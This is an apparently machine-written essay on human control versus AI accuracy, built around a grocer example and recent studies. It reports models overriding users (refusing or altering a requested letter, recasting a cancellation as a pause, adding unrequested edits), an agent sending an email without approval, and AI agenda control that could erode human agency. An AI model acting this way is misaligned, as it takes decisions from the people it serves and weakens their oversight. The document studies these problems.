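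A control that has no effect may leave its users worse off. Suppose the grocer hears about a street fair and sets the idle slider for local events to high. Believing that the program now accounts for the fair, they don't phone the bakery for 20 more loaves, which would have changed the order. An experiment that measures satisfaction over a minute or two doesn't capture this loss.

A common reply to the defence is that users must be able to endorse the deception once they know about it. Some designs would easily pass this test. Few people would object if they learned that a progress bar may move smoothly while the computer works in bursts. The grocer who lost sales at the street fair, however, would surely object to the deception. The test resembles Scanlon's view that an institution is legitimate only if its defenders can justify it to each person it affects, on grounds that the person could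 not reasonably reject.

The test is hard to apply. Telling people about a placebo may destroy its effect, and asking a sample of users shows only what the sample thinks. When Yun and colleagues revealed how their companion chatbot had steered its users, one user didn't mind and another would rather not have known. A company can't justify a fake control by disclosing it in the terms of service either, because users can accept the terms without endorsing the control. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon describes somebody rushing to finish a project who clicks "Agree" on terms they have no time to read, because a software update keeps interrupting them.

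The benefits of deception also look too small to justify it, since placebo sliders did little to raise satisfaction in the largest experiment. If a small amount of real control can win people over with almost no loss of accuracy, as it did with the exam forecasts, designers rarely need fake control.

### Questions with no correct answer

Questions like "Is this relationship right for me?" have no answer that a researcher could look up. The answer depends partly on the person's own values, which they may still be working out. An AI system can be accurate only about the surrounding facts, such as what a job pays when someone is deciding whether to take it. Accuracy therefore can't outweigh control on these questions, and the argument for giving people a real say is easiest to make here.

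*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between asking a chatbot to make a judgement ("Does this text mean that she is upset?") and asking it for help in forming one ("What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?"). In about 140,000 messages that 52 Americans sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026, the share that asked the chatbot to make a judgement rose steadily.

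Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly identified the role they most often gave the AI. Making decisions for them was the most common role in their messages, but it ranked only fourth when they described their own habits. They thought they often asked the AI to lay out different perspectives, but this was one of the rarest uses. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and four wanted to use it more.

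Their discomfort is some evidence that people care about having a real say as well as feeling that they have one. One participant asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" But the wording may have prompted some of the discomfort. The labels in the analysis for the two kinds of request were "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud to score high on the first. People can also ask for a verdict without obeying it. Cheng and colleagues cite research on how people who flip a coin over a decision react to the result in ways that reflect what they already wanted. Similarly, someone who is disappointed to read "take the job" has learned that they may not want it, and can still decide for themselves.

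What people want also depends on when they are asked. Cheng and colleagues showed 200 people pairs of answers to personal questions. One answer in each pair supplied the judgement, and the other left more of it to the user. People preferred the answers that supplied the judgement, but chose the others when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. Of the 52 people who had shared their messages, only six leaned towards an AI that tells them what to do. A company that gave users whatever they liked best at the time would probably give them less of a say than they want on reflection.

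### Letting a learner get it wrong

Suppose the grocer's daughter will take over the shop. The program misses the day's demand by six loaves on average, and she misses by 15 in her first month. Letting her place the orders wastes more bread, but if the program places them all, she may never learn why demand rises before a holiday. Mill's claim that abilities improve only with use is a reason to accept the waste.

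People learn from mistakes only if they find out about them, a qualification that the claim needs but Mill omits. A shopkeeper can order too little bread for years if nobody counts the customers who leave without any.

A fake control would be worse than none for her. If she dragged a slider that did nothing to high and the shop sold out of bread, she might conclude that her adjustment had been too small, when the bakery had never received it. Learners need to know accurately what their actions change. They also need the confidence to continue after a bad week, and Taylor and Brown's evidence about persistence is most relevant here. But real control can give them that confidence if the tasks are small enough for a beginner to succeed at some of them.

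How much a person should give up to keep her own skill depends on how she will use it. If the program will always be available and always be better, keeping the skill has little practical benefit, and the remaining reason to keep it is Mill's belief that exercising judgement is part of living well. If the program sometimes fails, she can fall back on her skill. Polish doctors who had got used to AI found fewer growths when they worked without it, possibly because they had lost some of that skill.

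Trainee surgeons also need to practise, but their patients are the ones who suffer from the mistakes. That is a reason to supervise trainees and use simulators, but not to stop training them, since future patients will need surgeons.

### Choosing from a list that an AI has made

People can choose freely and still have little control if somebody else sets their options. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) call it agenda control when an AI sets the options. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a choice if they agree.

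Suppose the grocer has two partners, Ana and Ben, and the three decide by majority, so any two of them form a decisive coalition. AI could reduce their power in three ways. It could replace some of them, so that fewer people decide. It could vote alongside them. If two AI systems had votes, a majority would be three out of five, so two people could no longer decide alone, but the two AIs would need only one person to agree with them. Or it could leave all the votes with the three people and control the agenda.

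To see how agenda control works, suppose the three partners want to open a second shop and an AI is searching for a site. It finds three sites, which the partners would rank as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The grocer** | Market | Station | Harbour |
| **Ana** | Station | Harbour | Market |
| **Ben** | Harbour | Market | Station |

If the AI presents only the market and the station, the market wins by two votes to one, because the grocer and Ben prefer it. If it presents only the station and the harbour, the station wins, and if it presents only the harbour and the market, the harbour wins. The AI can therefore make any of the three sites win by leaving out one of the others, although it has no vote and the partners vote as they wish.

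The partners would probably feel fully in control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded, and that losing agency in this way might even feel like a relief. There would be no reason to object if only the feeling of control mattered, but there is one if people should have a real say, because somebody who doesn't know that the station was available can't direct anything towards it.

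Boudreaux goes further, saying that humans would no longer be in charge once AI had shaped all the options they see. That seems too strong, because people have always chosen from lists that others made. The grocer buys from a wholesaler's catalogue and doesn't feel controlled by it. It matters more whether the partners can look beyond the list and whether they chose its criteria. If they had told the AI to drop any site above a certain rent, a site could be missing because of their own decision.

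Boudreaux's larger worry is that millions of decisions to delegate, each of which may be sensible, could together leave no human really deciding anything, and that people might by then lack the skills to take control back. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking who belongs to the smallest decisive coalitions over time. The extreme case in their model is a single such coalition that decides everything. The model shows what to measure but doesn't establish how far the process has gone, and RAND is still developing audits to take those measurements.

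### When other people pay for the mistakes

A doctor might overrule a diagnostic AI because they prefer to trust their own judgement. If the AI alone would misdiagnose 40 patients in 1,000 and the doctor would misdiagnose 55 by overruling it, the doctor's changes cause 15 more wrong diagnoses. One objection to the arguments for control is that accuracy should take priority in such cases, because nobody is entitled to satisfaction that harms other people's health.

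Philosophers who defend control mostly limit that defense to choices about one's own life. Mill restricted his principle to actions that people take at their own risk. Scanlon's reasons for valuing choice give little support to choosing how other people live. The doctor's pride in their own skill may have what Scanlon calls demonstrative value, but it is a poor reason to risk a misdiagnosis.

The patient has a much better claim to control than the doctor. A well-informed patient might ask for the doctor's judgement even though the AI is more accurate, but the risk would be their own. Other patients would want the doctor to offer them the choice, even though they would leave it to the doctor. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, discusses patients who do not want to choose between two very similar antibiotics but may still value the opportunity. He explains this using Scanlon's idea of symbolic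 value.

In some cases, even people who bear the risk have little reason to want control. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) notes that driverless cars must avoid accidents in a split second, with no time to consult a person. Scanlon's conditions for restricting people's choices for their own good fit this case well. The possible loss is very serious, and a passenger's choice would not help prevent it. Emergency braking is also not a way of expressing one's personality, and taking the decision away insults no one in particular because everyone is too slow. The passenger should still choose where to go.

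Defenders of human control can reply that somebody must be answerable for the decision, whether or not having control satisfies the doctor. Scanlon's account of blame helps to explain why. We can ask a person "Why do you think you can treat me this way?" because their decision depended on what they took to be good reasons, and they can defend it, explain it or admit that it was wrong. Their height doesn't depend on their reasons, so it makes no sense to ask them to justify it. If a hospital tells an injured patient only that the software produced the diagnosis, nobody has responded to the patient's complaint.

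A related reason is contestability, the ability of people to challenge a decision about them and get it changed. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan application because of a debt owed by someone else with the same name. If the applicant can contest the rejection, the bank may correct the error, which improves accuracy. But even an applicant whose challenge fails has received reasons and a hearing. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in fields such as democratic government and military operations, partly for legitimacy and partly so that people can reverse course.

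These are good reasons for some kinds of human control, but not all. The bank can give its customers a hearing without letting a loan officer change applications on a hunch beforehand. A hospital can make a named person responsible for choosing the AI, checking its record and responding to complaints without requiring that person to overrule individual diagnoses. An overseer who can't understand or change the outcome provides no accountability and may only take the blame, as Green warned about government algorithms.

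People who put accuracy first and people who defend control therefore agree on more than the doctor's case suggests. Both would refuse to let the doctor's preference decide the matter, but would let patients take risks with their own health. Neither sees value in an overseer who has formal authority but no means of judging. When someone is deciding whether to leave a partner or a job, people who put accuracy first can ask only that the person get the facts right.

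They still disagree about cases where a human decision-maker is truly answerable to the people affected but makes somewhat more mistakes than the AI would. If a doctor made 15 more misdiagnoses per 1,000 than the AI, most patients would presumably choose the AI and accept a hearing afterwards. But a bank's customers might reasonably prefer a person who has to look at their case and explain the decision, even if that meant one more mistake per 1,000 loan applications.

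## How an AI system should leave its user in control

People's control over an AI system depends largely on how it behaves while they are using it. To have real control, they need to be able to make choices that change what happens, and to know enough to make those choices.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed rules for their models that cover user control. Anthropic published *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does the same for the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about what they can and can't do. Both companies admit that their models don't always follow the rules.

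### Asking, offering, disagreeing and admitting doubt

Suppose the grocer types "double the bread order for the weekend", which could mean Saturday or both days. The assistant can ask which, and the grocer's answer will decide what the bakery delivers. Answering takes perhaps 20 seconds. If a guess would be wrong one time in five and take half an hour to put right, guessing loses six minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If a guess would be wrong one time in 50 and take a minute to fix, guessing loses about a second on average, so the assistant should guess and mention its assumption. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and OpenAI wants its models to avoid trivial questions. Sometimes an assistant can show its plan instead of asking. In March 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT that can show its plan at the start, so that users can redirect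 it while it works.

An assistant can also offer alternatives. Instead of proposing 60 loaves, it could say that 50 would probably sell out by mid-afternoon and 70 would probably leave some to throw away. The grocer can then decide whether waste or empty shelves are worse, which can't be settled by a forecast. But alternatives take time to read, and whoever selects them influences the decision, as the AI did when it chose which shop sites to show the partners. Users may also prefer a verdict. When someone asks whether to end a relationship, OpenAI wants the model to help them think about what has changed, not simply tell them to leave. But in the experiment on personal questions described earlier, people preferred answers that gave a judgement, at least at first.

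A third option is to disagree openly and then do as the user asks. In Anthropic's example, a programmer wants Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude thinks is wrong. Claude can voice its concerns, but should then try to fix the bug the programmer's way. The programmer still makes the decision and hears a reason to reconsider it, though this takes some time and may irritate them.

Finally, an assistant can say how sure it is. "60 loaves, but anything from 45 to 75 is possible" shows the grocer that their own knowledge might help. The doubt should be tied to particular answers, because people carry their impressions of an AI from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. People who thought the AI was 10 points more accurate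 at one task expected it to be three or four points more accurate at the next. They also changed their minds only about half as fast as the evidence warranted. A grocer whose chatbot corrects spelling perfectly may therefore trust its bread forecasts too much, and a general warning that AI makes mistakes won't show them which answers to doubt. Still, the 2024 review of people working with AI found only weak evidence that stating uncertainty improves decisions.

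### Testing whether chatbots support their users

In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What scores well | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask clarifying questions** | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 12.8% |
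| **Avoid value manipulation** | Cares more about something odd, such as palindromic numbers, than about money | Helping on the user's terms | 41.6% |
| **Correct misinformation** | Includes one false claim in a paragraph full of facts | Correcting it unprompted | 30.7% |
| **Defer important decisions** | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | Leaving the decision to the user | 38.7% |
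| **Encourage learning** | Asks for guidance without the answer | Guiding the user towards it | 30.5% |
| **Maintain social boundaries** | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the risks | 37.2% |

For each behaviour tested, the AI model GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups of similar messages and used the most typical one from each. Another model, o3, graded the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for each listed fault. In one test, a statistics student wanted help understanding a puzzling result without a direct explanation. A reply lost seven points for giving the complete answer and four for failing to ask guiding questions. One Claude model suggested an experiment the student could try and scored 10, while an older one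 explained the result and scored zero.

Anthropic's models did best overall, but no company led on all six behaviours. Anthropic's models averaged 60.7% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 21.2% for OpenAI's. They came last on accepting unusual values, with 23.3%, while Meta's scored highest at 56.2%. A general tendency to push back could explain both of Anthropic's results, since it helps when a user wants to hand over a decision but does harm when a user has unusual but legitimate priorities. An average across all six behaviours doesn't show this conflict.

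Good behaviour could also be fragile. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% on clarifying questions, while 12 of the 20 models scored under 10%. But Claude's score fell with almost any addition to the user's message, even a word limit.

To check the AI grader, o3, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people's agreement with the average of the other people was only 0.32, so o3 was a better guide to the typical human opinion than one person would have been. Four AI graders agreed with one another more closely, at 0.72 to 0.80, which may mean that they are consistent or that they share assumptions people don't hold.

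The larger problem is that the benchmark measures behaviour that should support agency, not whether anyone ends up with more control. Its users are simulated, so it can't show whether people later make better decisions or regret the ones they made. Some of the scoring is also debatable. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that an experienced user who knows a request is vague may prefer a quick guess to a question. In the tests of important decisions, the simulated user argues that the model should decide, so a model scores well by refusing what the user wants. The scores are also for models from 2024 and 2025, which companies have since replaced.

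### When a user insists on a wrong figure

When a person bases a decision on a mistake, respecting the decision conflicts with correcting the mistake. Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", and also to be honest and care about their long-term wellbeing. OpenAI compares its assistant to a conscientious employee who may politely object but respects the user's final decision. It also tells the assistant that, by default, it should not mislead anyone through false statements or important omissions.

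Suppose the grocer pays £1.20 for a loaf and wants a 40% margin, meaning the shop keeps 40% of the price. The grocer tells an assistant that this makes £1.68 and asks for price labels. The assistant replies that £1.68 is the cost plus 40%, which leaves the shop 48p, or 29% of the price, and that a 40% margin would need a price of £2.00. The grocer answers that they have worked out margins this way for 20 years and that £1.68 is right.

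If the assistant now agreed with the grocer, they would feel in charge but be badly informed. They would expect to keep £67 from 100 loaves but would keep only £48. If it printed labels for £2.00 without telling them, it would get the sum right but take the pricing decision away from them. The best response is to briefly repeat that the margin at £1.68 is 29%, then print the £1.68 labels. Although the margin at that price is a fact, the grocer decides what to charge, and they may have a good reason for choosing £1.68 if the supermarket opposite charges £1.70.

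Suppose the grocer instead replies that the bakery refunds 19p a loaf at the end of the month. A loaf then costs £1.01, so £1.68 does leave a 40% margin, and the assistant should say so. It should change its answer in response to new information but not to insistence. This behaviour may lower its ratings, as it did for Naveed and Fain's "objective" chatbot.

Deferring to the grocer becomes harder to defend if the grocer, still without any refund, asks the assistant to write a loan application that gives the margin as 40%. The bank would rely on that figure, and the grocer's right to set prices doesn't extend to misinforming a lender. The assistant should write 29% or leave the figure out, and tell the grocer which it has done.

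A user's protection also depends on the company that supplies the assistant. OpenAI treats honesty as a default that developers who build on its models can override with explicit instructions, although misleading people may still break its usage policies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a chatbot not to reveal which model it runs on, and the approved reply dodges the user's question. Developers can also give a chatbot a political slant, and the user may not know. Users who can't see these instructions may feel in control of a conversation that the developer has already influenced.

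### A letter that carries out a different decision

If an assistant quietly changed the grocer's price, the user would get the kind of document they asked for, but it would carry out a different decision. Yang (2026) calls this artifact substitution in *When History Overrides Intent*, and argues that being free to use or reject an AI's output doesn't by itself give people control over what that output does.

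Yang first tested whether models override users who change their minds. Six models each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive about the removal of a senior employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted the conclusion the two had been reaching, such as a letter offering Alex the job back. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only four. Claude usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. This resistance came from the earlier conversation, because the five models that Yang tested without it, including Claude, wrote the message every time.

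Claude's behaviour doesn't fit well with Anthropic's rule about voicing concerns and then doing the task. The models also made changes nobody had requested in 71 of the 197 messages they did write, mostly adding apologies or softening the wording. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 responses did this properly. Another 36 were emails that described the plan to sell shares to the public as merely paused or delayed, and the other 45 withheld the email. Newer models released since then may behave differently.

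Yang then tested how people respond, using an assistant whose replies were all written in advance. The 360 participants imagined that they had invested $10,000 in a start-up and, with the assistant's help, had written a letter recommending it to others. When a major backer pulled out, they chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

In one group, the assistant wrote the letter people had asked for, and 88% sent it. In another group of 60, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and didn't point out the change. People could read the whole letter on the screen and then send it, request changes or hold it back, and 45 of them (75%) sent it. This second group was no more likely than the first to say that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind. So most of them sent a letter that did not do what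 they had asked, even though they had the final say.

It is less clear how many of the 45 people who sent the wrong letter were misled. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted suspension and 11 said cancellation. Some may have read the letter and liked the idea, while others may have adjusted their answer to match what they had just sent. People were also undecided in general. In the group that got the right letter, 26 of 60 said afterwards that they preferred suspension, so at least 19 people had sent a cancellation they no longer wanted. No real money was at stake. The experiment shows that an approval step can fail to catch a major change, but not how often people would miss one when it mattered to them.

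Open disagreement had a different drawback, which was that fewer people sent a letter. When the assistant challenged the decision before writing anything, between 47% and 60% of people sent one, depending on how it objected. When it asked whether they wanted to hear its view or go straight ahead, 61% did. Every letter they sent was a cancellation, as instructed. The lower numbers may not be a loss, since some people may have stopped because the question made them realise they didn't want to cancel. No group received the requested letter together with an objection. Providing both would be closer to what Anthropic recommends, and it might have kept people informed without delaying their work.

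### An email sent without asking

Unwanted actions are harder to prevent with AI agents, which can send emails, change files and spend money. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, such as finding a payment deadline, comparing internship offers and emailing a professor. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

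The email task stood out because the agent sent the email without showing it to the students first. Their trust in the agent averaged 3.10 for this task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the others. Their wish for it to ask before acting averaged 4.65, while no other task scored above 2.85. All 20 students mentioned the missing confirmation in their comments. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

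Pochampally and colleagues use "delegation regret" to describe people's unhappiness when an agent does a job well but goes beyond what they would have authorised. They suggest it arises when other people see an action and nobody can undo it, and that high stakes alone are not enough. Students rarely wanted the agent to ask before checking which version of an assignment was ready to submit, even though the stakes were higher. They could still check its answer before acting on it.

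The email task also had the lowest rating for success, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the others, so doubts about quality may explain some of the drop in trust. With only one task of this kind, the study can't show whether students minded most that the email was permanent, that a professor would read it, or that it went out in their name. But the same students were happy to let the agent search their files without asking, which suggests that one setting for the whole agent would suit few people.

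### Why approval requests become a formality

One remedy is to make agents ask before they act, and 13 of the 20 students wanted stronger confirmation prompts. But OpenAI warns that repeated requests about trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything automatically. If an agent is nearly always right, "yes" is nearly always the correct answer, and reading each request carefully takes just as long whether or not anything is wrong. The agent also can't continue until the user clicks. After a few dozen harmless requests, the user clicks just to get the job done and no longer has any real control over what the agent does.

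Suppose the grocer's agent takes 100 actions a day, of which five, such as paying a supplier, could do serious damage. If it needs approval for all 100, the grocer might read the requests so hastily that they catch only one harmful mistake in ten. If it needs approval for only those five, they might catch eight in ten. Reviewing five requests at 30 seconds each would also take only two and a half minutes, compared with over eight minutes for 100 requests at five seconds each.

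These figures are invented, and they depend on the agent recognising every serious action. If it missed half of them, the grocer would never see half of the harmful mistakes and would catch four in ten, which is still better than one in ten. With these numbers, asking less often is better as long as the agent recognises more than an eighth of the serious actions. But the ones it misses could be the worst, so payments and messages to other people should probably always need approval.

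Developers can count how often users approve an agent's requests, but the count doesn't show whether users read them. If users approve 95%, the agent may be very reliable, or people may be clicking without looking. A better test would be to occasionally include a harmless request that users should reject, and measure how many users reject it.

When an assistant asks for approval, it also has to show the user what matters. Yang's participants could see the whole letter, and most approved it. Yang recommends that an assistant point out any important departure from the user's instructions separately from the document and get explicit approval for it. A line above the letter saying "This suspends your investment instead of cancelling it" would have been much harder to miss.

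Agents can also get permission for a whole job at once. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says they should fill in missing details while controlling the effects of their actions. For safety, the user and the agent should agree in advance on what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. In one example, before booking a business trip, an agent checks the dates, the hotel's location, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline in a single message. An agent must ask before going beyond the agreement, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. The grocer could similarly let an agent spend up to £150 a day with existing suppliers until Friday. That way the grocer does more of the thinking at the start, while paying attention, and less at eleven at night.

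Pochampally and colleagues suggest setting permissions for each type of action, so that a system might always ask the user before sending an email but never before searching files. They acknowledge that people may allow or forbid everything if the settings are too complicated.

### Making actions easy to undo

An approval request prevents a mistake only if the user spots it beforehand. If the action is reversible, the user can also correct the mistake afterwards, when they may know more. OpenAI wants agents to prefer actions that are easy to undo and to make backups before taking actions that aren't. An agent asked to delete old promotional emails might offer to archive them instead, so that the user can recover any they need.

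Making actions reversible takes storage space and sometimes time. For example, an agent that holds an email for ten minutes so the user can stop it also delays the reply. Some actions can't be undone at all, such as sending an email that a supplier has since read. People also can't reverse actions they don't know about. Eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file on the computer. A running list of the agent's actions would have shown them this without interrupting them for approval.

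For the bread order, the best protection may be the bakery's deadline. If the agent places the order at nine in the evening and the bakery accepts changes until four in the morning, the grocer doesn't have to approve anything. If they hear about the street fair at ten that night, they can still add 20 loaves.
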